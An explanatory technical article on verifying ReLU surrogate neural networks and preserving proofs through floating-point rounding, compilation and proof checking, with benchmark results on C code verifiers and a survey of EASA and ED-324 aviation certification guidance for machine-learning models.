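$f$ has an extra source of error because computing tanh, the sigmoid, GELU or SiLU requires an exponential or a similar function, which usually comes from a mathematical library. Manino and colleagues explain that the C standard leaves the behaviour of these functions to the implementation, and that common versions don't always return the correctly rounded result. The documentation of MUSL, a widely used library, guarantees correct rounding for the single-precision square root but only a small error for the other functions. Replacing the library or moving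 to another chip can therefore change the output of $f$ even if every addition happens in the same order. A proof about the program that runs $f$ needs an error bound for the particular library in use.

ReLU needs no library function and doesn't round, because it returns either its input or zero, and the floating-point format can hold both. The same is true of hard tanh if the program computes it by clamping its input. Murray's theory covers only networks whose activation functions are exact in floating point, so it excludes the sigmoid and tanh. Murray expects each activation that rounds would add one more term to the bound.

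Smooth functions can also lose useful properties when a program computes them. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a cheap S-shaped curve:

$$\mathrm{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}$$

SoftSign always rises over the real numbers, but in single precision it can fall. It gives 0.9375 for an input of 15, and about 0.93749994 for the next larger number tested, roughly 15.000003. The drop is tiny, but it contradicts any proof that assumes a larger input never gives a smaller output. Verifiers often make this assumption when they enclose an S-shaped curve. The formula uses only an addition and a division, so the problem isn't confined to complicated library routines.

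On a segment with a positive slope, a larger input never gives a smaller output when the program computes the segment with one multiplication and one addition, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The output can still drop very slightly at a knot, where the program switches to a different slope and intercept.

How the program computes the segments makes a large difference. Over the real numbers, hard tanh equals this sum of ReLUs:

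$$\max(0, z+1) - \max(0, z-1) - 1$$

For large $z$, the two ReLUs are both large and almost cancel. At $z = 2^{24}$ in single precision, $z + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$ while $z - 1$ is exact, so their difference is 1 instead of 2 and the formula returns 0 instead of 1. A neuron's input is unlikely to reach 16 million, but the same failure occurs at 2,048 in half precision and at 256 in bfloat16. Clamping the input instead gives exactly 1 in every case. The standard way to make a surrogate readable by a verifier can therefore be a poor way to run it. $f$ has no such problem at large inputs, because a reasonable tanh routine returns a value very close to 1.

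The weighted sums incur rounding error in both networks, and in $g$ they may be longer. If eight segments per neuron turn a layer of 100 neurons into 800 ReLUs, each neuron in the next layer adds 800 products instead of 100. In single precision, this raises the error factor $\gamma_n$ from about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and ReLU terms that cancel can increase the magnitudes that $\gamma_n$ multiplies. A program that looks up each segment's slope and intercept keeps the sums at 100 products. Its remaining advantage over a program that runs $f$ is that all its rounding comes from additions and multiplications, whose errors have known bounds on any hardware that follows the floating-point standard.

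## How can the proof be carried down to the code that runs?

A team can make a proof about $g$ hold for the running program by proving a slightly stricter property that leaves room for rounding errors. It can instead control the program's arithmetic and compilation so tightly that the program performs exactly the verified computation.

### Leaving a margin for rounding

Suppose the output must not exceed $L$, and rounding can change it by at most $E$. If the verifier proves that $g$ never exceeds $L - E$ in real arithmetic, the running program never exceeds $L$. In a classifier, as before, the winning class must lead by more than $2E$.

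A single neuron shows where $E$ comes from. Let it have 50 inputs between −1 and 1 and weights no larger than 0.1 in size, so that the absolute values of its 50 products add up to at most 5. The program rounds each product once when it multiplies, and again at every addition that the product passes through. Adding from left to right takes the first product through 49 additions, which makes 50 roundings, and no other order exceeds that. Each rounding multiplies the product by a factor between $1-u$ and $1+u$, so

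$$E \;\le\; \big((1+u)^{50} - 1\big) \times 5 \;\approx\; 250\,u$$

If the program instead adds the products in pairs, then adds the pairs in pairs, and so on, each product passes through at most six additions. That makes seven roundings, and the bound falls to about $35u$:

| format | any order | pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| double | $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| single | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
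| half | 0.12 | 0.017 |

To keep the single-precision output from exceeding 2, it is enough to prove that the exact output never exceeds 1.999985, whatever order the code adds the terms in. This bound also covers fused multiply-add, which skips a rounding, but not Winograd convolution, which computes sums that don't appear in the original formula.

The layer-by-layer recursion used earlier gives $E$ for a whole network. A verifier has usually computed the range of each neuron's values in the region, and using those ranges instead of ±1 for every neuron makes $E$ smaller.

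This remedy adds no computation when the product runs, and little when the verifier runs. The team has to trust that the hardware rounds in the standard way, that nothing overflows, and that the verifier read the same stored weights that the program uses. Depth and number format limit the remedy more than the number of neurons does. In the ten-layer example earlier, $E$ was about 0.5 even in single precision, and few properties hold by that large a margin.

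### Following the program's own order

The smaller bounds in the right-hand column hold only if the program adds in pairs. A team that knows the order of the additions can also compute interval bounds in that order, rounding outwards at each step. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds contain the running program's output if the calculation also follows the program's precision and rounding rules.

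Plain intervals give loose bounds, though, because they ignore that neurons share inputs. For the two-node tanh surrogate on inputs from 0 to 1.5, the calculation combines the largest value of the first node with the smallest value of the second and gives an upper bound of about 1.14. The true maximum is 0.863, and the limit was 0.87. Cutting the region into 120 slices of width 0.0125 lowers the bound to 0.8698, just under the limit. With five inputs, cutting each into 120 slices would produce about 25 billion boxes.

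The order of additions can also be hard to determine. Szász and colleagues hid a switch inside a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version of the switch is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$, then subtracts $2^{24}$. In single precision, left-to-right addition gives 512. If the program adds $2^{24}$ first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which makes the network misclassify almost everything. A verifier that follows the left-to-right order computes an interval containing only 512, so it misses the misclassifications.

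With an easier version of the switch, the network ran in PyTorch on a GPU and classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when given one image at a time. The library and the chip were the same in both cases, so a description of the program should include even the batch size.

That network was built to be fragile, and an ordinary surrogate's output would vary far less. But a proof for one order of summation doesn't cover the others. The practical course is to replace parallel sums with a plain loop on one processor core and turn off fused operations. Szász and colleagues also expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, but their paper doesn't propose such a verifier, so it doesn't report the network sizes for which this remedy would work.

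### Running integers instead

Integer addition gives the same result in every order, provided that nothing overflows. Fixed-point arithmetic uses this by storing each number as a whole number of small steps. With steps of 1/256, the coefficients of the two-node surrogate, 0.7616 and 0.5592, become 195 and 143 steps. If $X$ is the input in steps, the program computes

$$Y = 195\,X - 143\,\max(0,\, X - 256)$$

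where $Y$ counts steps of 1/65,536. Inputs from 0 to 1.5 correspond to whole values of $X$ from 0 to 384. The largest output is at $X = 384$, where $Y = 74{,}880 - 18{,}304 = 56{,}576$, or about 0.8633. The limit of 0.87 corresponds to 57,016, so the property holds. Every number here fits easily into a 32-bit integer, so the program produces exactly these values on any chip and after any correct compilation.

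The integer network isn't quite $g$, because its coefficients are now 0.7617 and 0.5586. This difference matters more in larger networks. If a neuron has 50 inputs between −1 and 1, and each weight moves by half a step, the weighted sum can shift by almost 0.1. Applying a proof about $g$ to the integer network would then require a bound on the difference, which is the transfer gap again. As before, the solution is to verify the integer network and run that.

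Deeper networks can't avoid rounding altogether. Multiplying two numbers measured in steps of 1/256 gives a result in steps of 1/65,536, and without rescaling the integers would get longer at every layer. A program usually rescales by dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder. For a sum $s$ that isn't negative, this means

$$s = 256\,q + r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 255$$

where $q$ is the new value and $q$ and $r$ are integers. A mixed-integer solver can represent this exactly, but it needs a variable with many possible values for each neuron, on top of the yes-or-no variable for the ReLU. A cheaper method treats the dropped remainder as an unknown error of less than one step. The proof is then sound for the integer program but may fail when the property is true.

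Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising alternative for this reason. They cite work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) in which the quantised network (one converted to low-precision numbers) has a bounded rounding error.

Other researchers verify the integer arithmetic exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues list three approaches: SMT solvers that treat each number as a string of bits, integer or mixed-integer programming, and, for some networks whose numbers take only two values, solvers for true-or-false formulas. Verifiers designed for real numbers can't simply switch to integers, because they represent the problem differently. Converting the network to integers may also make the product less accurate. A good conversion to eight-bit integers, the usual choice, preserves the floating-point network's accuracy, but the team has to measure that on the integer version.

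### Verifying the C code

Software verifiers work on programs instead of networks. They read C code with a condition at the end and try to prove that no input makes the condition fail. Many of them translate the program into a logical formula about individual bits, so a single-precision multiplication becomes a circuit that multiplies two 24-bit numbers and rounds the result. This handles rounding exactly in principle, but networks contain so many multiplications that the formula can become too large to solve in practice.

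Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, assembled 32 networks with 607 properties in plain C, and found that existing verifiers struggled to give correct answers. Manino and colleagues later expanded the collection to 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the expected answer to each problem in advance, and gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. These four gave the most correct answers:

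| verifier | correct | wrongly "safe" | wrongly "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |

A wrong "unsafe" verdict wastes an engineer's time, but running the program on the reported input should show the mistake. PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts are worse, because they could lead to a faulty program being used in a product.

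Size was the main obstacle. ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 problems about a single layer with two to ten values, but only 16 of the 108 about small networks with layers 4 to 24 neurons wide. Ten of those 16 had layers of four neurons. The other six had wider layers, but ESBMC only had to find a counterexample in each, which is easier than proving that none exists. It solved six of the 96 problems about ReLU networks that approximate a polynomial.

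Replacing $f$ with $g$ removes one difficulty, the calls to tanh and the exponential. On activation functions alone, CBMC gave 23 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. When Manino and colleagues supplied the C source of a mathematical library, nearly all of CBMC's wrong answers on problems with such calls disappeared. But CBMC also made mistakes on piecewise-linear networks, giving 41 correct answers and 24 wrong ones on a set of ReLU networks that encode logic puzzles.

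Progress has been uneven. In 2022 and 2023, ESBMC implemented one of its algorithms incorrectly, and nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark came out. On the current benchmark, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none with its 2024 version. Its 2025 version answered 231 problems correctly and ten incorrectly, and its 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none incorrectly.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how often the implementation gap changes an answer. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties that real-number verifiers had reported false, converted the networks to C, and ran the code on the reported counterexamples. The code also violated 206 of the properties. For the other two, no reported counterexample worked on the compiled program. The comparison covers only properties reported false, so it doesn't show how many proofs of safety would fail.

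### Simple code and a verified compiler

A proof about C code, or a rounding bound based on the code's order of operations, is useful only if the compiler preserves what the code does. This is easier to ensure when the code is simple.

*ACETONE* introduced a tool that generates C code from a description of a trained feed-forward network, for use in safety-critical systems. The code runs on a general-purpose processor without a machine-learning library. A separate tool, OTAWA, can estimate the code's worst-case execution time, which matters in an aircraft because a correct output that arrives late may be useless.

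In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) explain what ACETONE's developers mean by preserving the network's semantics: the generator writes code for the operations in the network's description, and the code's outputs on test data are very close to the training framework's, within numerical error. That is good engineering evidence, but comparing two programs on a finite set of inputs doesn't prove that the C code computes $g$ to within a known error everywhere.

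The 2026 extension spreads a network over several processor cores. It treats each layer as a separate task, schedules each task on a core before the program runs, and leaves each layer's sequential C code unchanged. This suits order-aware bounds, because moving a whole layer to another core doesn't change the order of its additions. Splitting a layer into smaller tasks could change that order if the split divides a neuron's sum. The method suits small and medium-sized networks on processors without dedicated accelerators. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say the aviation industry isn't yet ready to install accelerators, so this restriction may matter less there than elsewhere.

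CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, can carry the proof from C to assembly. According to its main theorem, if compilation succeeds and the C program has well-defined behaviour, the assembly code behaves only in ways that the C program allows. CompCert's definition of C permits exactly one result for each floating-point addition or multiplication, the one that the IEEE standard prescribes for single or double precision, rounded to the nearest number with ties going to the even one. The compiler therefore can't reorder a sum, fuse a multiplication with an addition or keep extra digits if that would change the result.

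CompCert preserves the program's rounding errors. If the C code returns 0 for $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, so does the compiled program. The team still needs a rounding bound to connect the C code to $g$, but CompCert ensures that a bound derived from the C code also holds for the assembly code.

The theorem doesn't cover the assembler and linker, the processor, or other software that changes the processor's rounding mode. It also doesn't cover the precompiled library functions that $f$ usually needs, whereas a program that runs $g$ can consist entirely of code that CompCert compiles. The main drawback is slower code, because CompCert doesn't target GPUs and skips many of the optimisations that make neural networks fast.

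### Checking the verifier's proof

All of this assumes that the verifier was right about $g$. Some verifiers reduce the need for that trust by producing a proof certificate, a record that a simpler program can check.

The four-row example at the beginning shows what such a record contains. The network was $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$, and the property was that $y$ never exceeds 1.2. Suppose both nodes are on and a counterexample exists. Then $x \ge 1$, $y > 1.2$, and

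$$y - h_1 + 2h_2 = 0, \qquad h_1 - x = 0, \qquad h_2 - x + 1 = 0$$

Multiplying these equations by 1, 1 and −2 and adding them gives $x + y = 2$. But $x + y$ is more than 2.2, so no counterexample exists in this case. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. The full certificate is a tree, with a branch for each choice between on and off and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

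In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou, a verifier that, like Reluplex, builds on the simplex algorithm. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, producing the certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average. But the program that checked them was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so users had to take its correctness on trust.

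Desmartin, Isac and colleagues removed most of the remaining need for trust with the checker described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The checker calculates with exact numbers, and they proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. They tried it on a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU nodes and a robot controller with 32, and it accepted all 456 certificates tested. Marabou took between five and six seconds per query, its own checker took a small fraction of a second, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds.

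These experiments ran with some of Marabou's shortcuts for narrowing each neuron's range turned off. Larger networks need those shortcuts, and although the checker can process them, nobody has yet proved that part of the checker correct. The proof also starts from the constraints Marabou produced, so an error in translating the network file into constraints would go unnoticed.

Certificates are another reason to prefer a piecewise-linear network, because Marabou doesn't produce them when it has to enclose smooth curves. But they don't narrow the implementation gap, because the checker confirms a statement about $g$ over the real numbers, not about how a chip adds 50 products.

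### One language for the network and the program

Cordeiro and colleagues, who named the implementation gap, argue that it persists because each stage uses its own language. Engineers train a network in one framework, export it to ONNX, write the property in another format and deploy a program in C or on a GPU. No common definition connects these descriptions.

ONNX is vaguely defined. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output, and refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch for other details. Proving that a C program implements a network file requires an exact definition of what the file means. A working group has begun to define a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

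Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifiers that examine the actual programs or a proof that the verified network's guarantees also hold for its implementation. They favour a single language that can express the training code, the network, its properties and the floating-point numbers it uses. The language would have dependent types, which let the compiler check facts that a programmer states in a program's types, such as the length of a list.

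They also compare existing tools on five features: precise definitions, links to real-world quantities, treatment of the implementation gap, proof certificates and support for training. No tool has all five, and α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest verifiers, has none. The diagnosis is convincing, but a new language would take years to build, and engineers would have to leave their current frameworks. A team with a small surrogate can assemble much of the same argument from existing tools.

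### Joining the pieces on one network

The published demonstrations mostly cover different steps between the proof and the running code, on different networks. Desmartin and colleagues checked proofs about real-number networks, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues generated and timed C code. Manino and colleagues came closer to combining the steps, using three control networks for balancing a pole, flying in formation and docking a spacecraft. Real-number verifiers had given verdicts on 296 properties of these networks, and Manino and colleagues converted the networks to C and tried to verify the code as well. CBMC settled 80 of the properties, and the other seven tools settled none.

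For a small surrogate, the steps could fit together as follows:

1. Marabou proves that $g$ stays below the limit by at least $E$, and the Imandra checker accepts the certificate.
2. A generator such as ACETONE turns $g$ into simple, sequential C code.
3. A rounding bound shows that this code stays within $E$ of $g$.
4. CompCert compiles the code without changing any result.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on review and testing. A mistake in the generator, such as a wrong index or a swapped weight, would invalidate the rounding bound, which assumes that the code follows the formula for $g$. For a network with a few neurons, a software verifier might catch such a mistake.

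A surrogate with a single input can be checked more directly, by running the compiled program on the product's own chip for every possible input value. This would test the generator, the compiler and the rounding together, without a proof about any of them. Manino and colleagues established some of their reference answers by running the code on every possible single-precision number in the range. There are about 1.07 billion such numbers between 0 and 1.5, so a chip that evaluates the two-node surrogate a million times a second would finish in 18 minutes, but with two such inputs the test would take about 36,000 years.

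## What do certification rules ask of the model that runs?

An aircraft maker can use a chain of proofs from $g$ to machine code only if a regulator accepts it. Under draft aviation guidance, the developer should verify a trained model, record exactly what it computes, and show that the program in the aircraft keeps the verified properties. If a later change alters the model's behaviour, the model goes back to the learning stage under the guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A team that wants to run $g$ should therefore replace $f$ with $g$ before verification begins.

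### A V for learning and a V for implementation

Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other, testing each stage against its requirements. A reviewer can trace every piece of code to the requirement it serves. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31.

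EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped process from an earlier joint project. In the first V of the W, engineers collect data, train the model and check it against requirements for accuracy, stability and robustness. In the second V, they turn the finished model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify that program.

A written description of the model connects the two. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, explain that it should record the model's operations, their connections and the trained weights, but nothing that matters only during training, such as the learning rate. If the description is unambiguous and the program follows it faithfully, the developer doesn't have to repeat all the checks from the first V on the aircraft's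 computer.

### Guidance without binding rules

No binding European rule yet specifically covers machine learning in aircraft. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, dated March 2024 (EASA, 2026), covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, though it isn't definitive guidance.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

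EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. However, the rulemaking builds on the older Issue 02, according to EASA's outline of the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Issue 02 is therefore a reasonable guide to what the rules will require, though the wording may change.

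Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are jointly writing a matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but an annual report from that month still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for the standard in mid-2027.

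The draft standard also excludes the most critical software. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition is limited to level C and below, and to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. If a failure of the function would call for level A or B, the developer can't use this edition, however strong the proof about $g$ is.

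### What EASA asks of a changed model

Issue 02 numbers its objectives. Those starting with LM concern learning, and those starting with IMP concern implementation. EASA calls the model in its executable form the inference model. These are the objectives that matter most for a surrogate:

| objective | what the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| LM-15 | "capture the description of the resulting ML model" |
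| IMP-04 | ensure that any change after training is "identified and validated for its impact on the model behaviour and performance" |
| IMP-05 | "plan and execute appropriate development assurance processes" for the software or hardware |
| IMP-06 | verify that no change "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| IMP-08 | measure how well the inference model performs on the test data, and record the result |

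IMP-04 covers conversion, which moves the model into another format or removes parts used only in training, and optimisation, which adapts it to the aircraft's computer. During implementation, the developer may make only optimisations that "do not affect the behaviour or performance of the trained model". Any others should be "fed back to the learning management process", so that the developer verifies the changed model there.

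Under IMP-01, the developer states in advance how far the program's outputs may differ from the trained model's, then judges each optimisation against that limit. Without this tolerance, "do not affect" would rule out almost every optimisation, including EASA's own permitted examples, fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution, which both change a network's outputs slightly.

Other objectives repeat checks from the first V. After showing that the trained model is stable under sensor noise and robust in adverse conditions, the developer must show the same for the inference model. IMP-07 requires the developer to analyze differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verification, including their mathematical libraries. A developer who verifies every property on the target computer can skip that analysis.

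EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness, although it considers them currently limited to local evaluations. It expects IMP-06 to require some specific method of this kind. A proof about $g$ could therefore support several objectives, but not those on data quality or human factors.

### Four levels of replication

"Preserving the model" can mean anything from computing the same formula to producing the same bits. Valot and colleagues separate four levels, SL0 to SL3, each of which adds detail to the one before. The two-node tanh surrogate from earlier, $g(x) = 0.7616\max(0,x) - 0.5592\max(0,x-1)$, shows what they add:

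| level | what the description specifies | for the two-node surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL0 | the mathematical functions | the formula, over the real numbers |
| SL1 | the number format, and what happens if a result doesn't fit | 32-bit floating point, with its overflow rules |
| SL2 | each elementary operation and its order | subtract 1 from $x$, apply both ReLUs, multiply twice, subtract |
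| SL3 | how the compiler and hardware carry out each operation | separate instructions, each rounding to the nearest 32-bit number |

A complete verifier usually proves its result at SL0. To carry the proof down to the program with a rounding bound that holds for any order of additions, a team must know the format from SL1 and assume standard rounding. To use interval bounds that follow the program's own order, it must also know SL2 and much of SL3.

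$g$ is also easier to describe at SL2 than $f$. A description of a tanh network has to specify how the program approximates tanh, typically with a polynomial, and the order in which it evaluates the terms. ReLU only needs a comparison with zero. ONNX, the usual file format, roughly reaches SL0 but not SL1, because it doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. The team has to add the missing details whichever network it runs.

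At SL3, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the trained model did in the training framework. This requires the embedded processor to reproduce the training server's rounding. Valot and colleagues mention an earlier attempt on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which took considerable resources. They propose allowing small differences as long as the model still meets its requirements.

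### Fitting the error into the slack

Suppose the average error must not exceed some limit, and the trained model stays below it with room to spare. The program may then use up that room, which is the requirement's slack. For test sample $i$, let $y_i$ be the true value, $p_i$ the trained model's prediction and $q_i$ the program's. If no prediction changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |q_i - y_i| \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |p_i - y_i| + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |q_i - p_i| \;\le\; \text{MAE} + \varepsilon$$

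where MAE is the trained model's mean absolute error.

One of the industrial cases is a recurrent network that estimates an aircraft's weight in flight. On 4,288 test samples, its mean absolute error was 0.053, and the limit was 0.07. The program therefore meets the limit if no prediction changes by more than 0.017. On an embedded PowerPC processor, the C program's largest change was about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, over 20,000 times smaller than that margin. With bfloat16 numbers on a server, the largest change was 0.02, which is too large for this rule to guarantee that the error stays within the limit.

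A model usually has several requirements, and the strictest one decides. For the weight estimator this was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. It was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, which Valot and colleagues translate into a largest permitted change of 0.008. For their second case, a small ReLU network that estimates loads on a helicopter, they give 0.015. The largest changes they observed were:

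| number format | weight estimator | load estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single precision, on the PowerPC | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| half precision | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |

They accept the first, second and fourth rows for both networks, and 14-bit integers for the weight estimator only. (They reject the two values of 0.01 in the last column even though 0.01 is below 0.015. The table may cut off digits instead of rounding them.)

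The margins for $R^2$ look too generous, however. $R^2$ depends on the mean squared error. If the trained model is wrong by $\delta_i$ on a sample and the program moves its prediction by $\varepsilon_i$, the squared error becomes

$$(\delta_i + \varepsilon_i)^2 = \delta_i^2 + 2\,\varepsilon_i\delta_i + \varepsilon_i^2$$

Valot and colleagues bound the average of the middle term using the model's bias, which is its average signed error. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, but the program could make both kinds worse. If two samples have errors of 0.1 and −0.1, the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 0.01. If the program then moves each prediction another 0.01 away from the truth, the mean squared error rises to 0.0121, which exceeds their formula's upper bound of 0.0101.

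Replacing the bias with the MAE corrects the bound. Using the published, rounded figures, the permitted change then falls to about 0.003 for both networks. The single-precision programs still pass, with changes about 4,000 times smaller than the limit. In half precision, the weight estimator's largest change was also about 0.003, so the figures are too rounded to show whether it passes.

This doesn't mean that any accepted program broke a requirement on the test data, since the developer can calculate $R^2$ from the program's own predictions, as IMP-08 requires. The margin is useful because it lets an implementation team check the program against the trained model without knowing the true values or the metrics, so the team can also use unlabelled inputs.

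### From test samples to every input

Valot and colleagues measured the largest change on a finite dataset. For the weight estimator, a change within the margin on all 4,288 samples is good evidence about similar inputs. But if the samples were independent, about 7 inputs in 10,000 could still exceed the margin, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Even their definition of bit-exact replication requires equality only on the samples in the dataset.

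The requirements are also mostly averages. An MAE of 0.07 allows a much larger error on a single input. A verifier's result, such as "$g$ never exceeds 0.87 for any input from 0 to 1.5", covers every input in the range, and a comparison on samples can't show that it also holds for the program. Szász and colleagues built a network to fail only on images given one at a time, and it would have passed a comparison run in batches.

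The slack rule works for a proof once the comparison covers the whole region. The proof's margin then replaces the slack, and a rounding bound replaces the largest change seen on the samples. The two-node surrogate passes this test easily in single precision. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of their threshold to future work. They also suggest a weaker alternative, bounding the probability of exceeding the threshold, and question whether the test set that IMP-08 relies on is enough to verify an implementation.

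A regulator would also want a reason to trust the verifier. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (formal approval for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Conventional avionics guidance treats other software tools much the same way. A small proof checker would therefore help, because the developer could qualify it instead of a large verifier.

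### Before or after verification

If $g$ replaces $f$ before the first V's verification, $g$ is the model under certification. The LM-15 description covers $g$, the team measures accuracy, stability and robustness on $g$, and the second V compares the program with $g$. The approximation error between $f$ and $g$ therefore doesn't count against the implementation tolerance. The original network $f$ becomes part of the development history, much like a teacher network.

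If the team deploys the surrogate instead of $f$, test results from $f$ no longer count as results for the certified model. The team should choose the number of segments without looking at the final test data, because if it tries several surrogates on that data and keeps the best, that surrogate's score will be biased upward.

If $g$ replaces $f$ after verification, the swap changes a verified model, so IMP-04 and IMP-06 apply. The original network $f$ must then meet the requirement on its own. In the tanh example, $f$ reaches 0.905, which exceeds the limit of 0.87, so there is no verified property for $g$ to preserve. If $f$ can be proved safe directly, the main reason for building $g$ no longer applies.

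The error introduced by the swap must also fit within the tolerance. For the three-layer tanh network considered earlier, segments of width 0.25 gave an error bound of 0.078. That is more than four times too large for a slack of 0.017, like the weight estimator's for MAE. Because the error shrinks with the square of the width, segments of about 0.11 would be narrow enough, but this would require more than twice as many segments and make the proof harder. Neither industrial case tested such a swap. The load estimator already uses ReLU, and the weight estimator multiplies activations together, so replacing its curves with straight segments wouldn't make it piecewise linear.

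EASA's wording supports treating a replacement that noticeably changes behaviour as a new model. Such a change sends the team back to the learning process, where it has to verify $g$, so starting with $g$ gets the team to that step sooner. This holds even if IMP-04, which applies to "any post-training model transformation", is read to cover $g$ whenever the replacement happens, because $g$ comes from a trained $f$.

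A very fine surrogate is harder to classify. Programs already approximate tanh with polynomials, and Valot and colleagues treat the choice of approximation as a detail of SL2. A table with thousands of short segments could reasonably count as another way to compute tanh, if its error is within the tolerance. $f$ would then remain the certified model. A team could test $f$ for accuracy in the first V and use a proof about $g$ as evidence that the inference model is robust in the second. But a table that fine makes complete verification slow, so this route suits very small networks best.

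EASA treats replacing or modifying an approved model as reuse, which raises questions such as whether the operating conditions still match those of the original approval. An operator who wanted to replace an approved $f$ with $g$ would therefore need to make a new case for $g$, even if the two networks had agreed on every recorded flight.

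## Has anyone shipped a verified surrogate?

Aviation has some of the best-documented attempts, but there is no public evidence that a verified surrogate is in service there. The closest attempt is a set of ReLU networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Researchers trained them to replace a very large lookup table and proved many properties of them, but the standard system still uses the table.

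A genuine case would pass four tests:

1. The network that runs is piecewise linear.
2. It stands in for something else, such as a smooth network, a lookup table or a slow calculation.
3. The proof is about that same network.
4. The network is in service, not in a simulation or a demonstration.

The stand-in test is generous. The proposal to run $g$ starts from a smooth network, and none of the networks below replaced one.

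### From a table to a network

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It follows a long list of hand-written rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table. (The first author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz is the first author of the Reluplex paper.)

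To build the table, engineers divide all possible encounters into a grid of states. They assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to alerts, then work backwards in time from the collision to find the expected penalty of each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up these expected penalties and picks the advisory with the lowest.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises left and right turns. Its table for turns, described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), uses seven variables to describe an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds and the previous advisory. These produce 120 million grid points with five advisories each, or 600 million numbers. The full calculation filled hundreds of gigabytes, and removing points where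 the values changed smoothly still left over 2 GB.

Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on existing ones, which meant less than about 120 MB. Storing the table's numbers in half precision would still have taken 1.2 GB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A ReLU network needed 2.4 MB.

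The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a network that matches the table's scores closely can still swap them. When the table advised a turn, a network trained with the usual squared error gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

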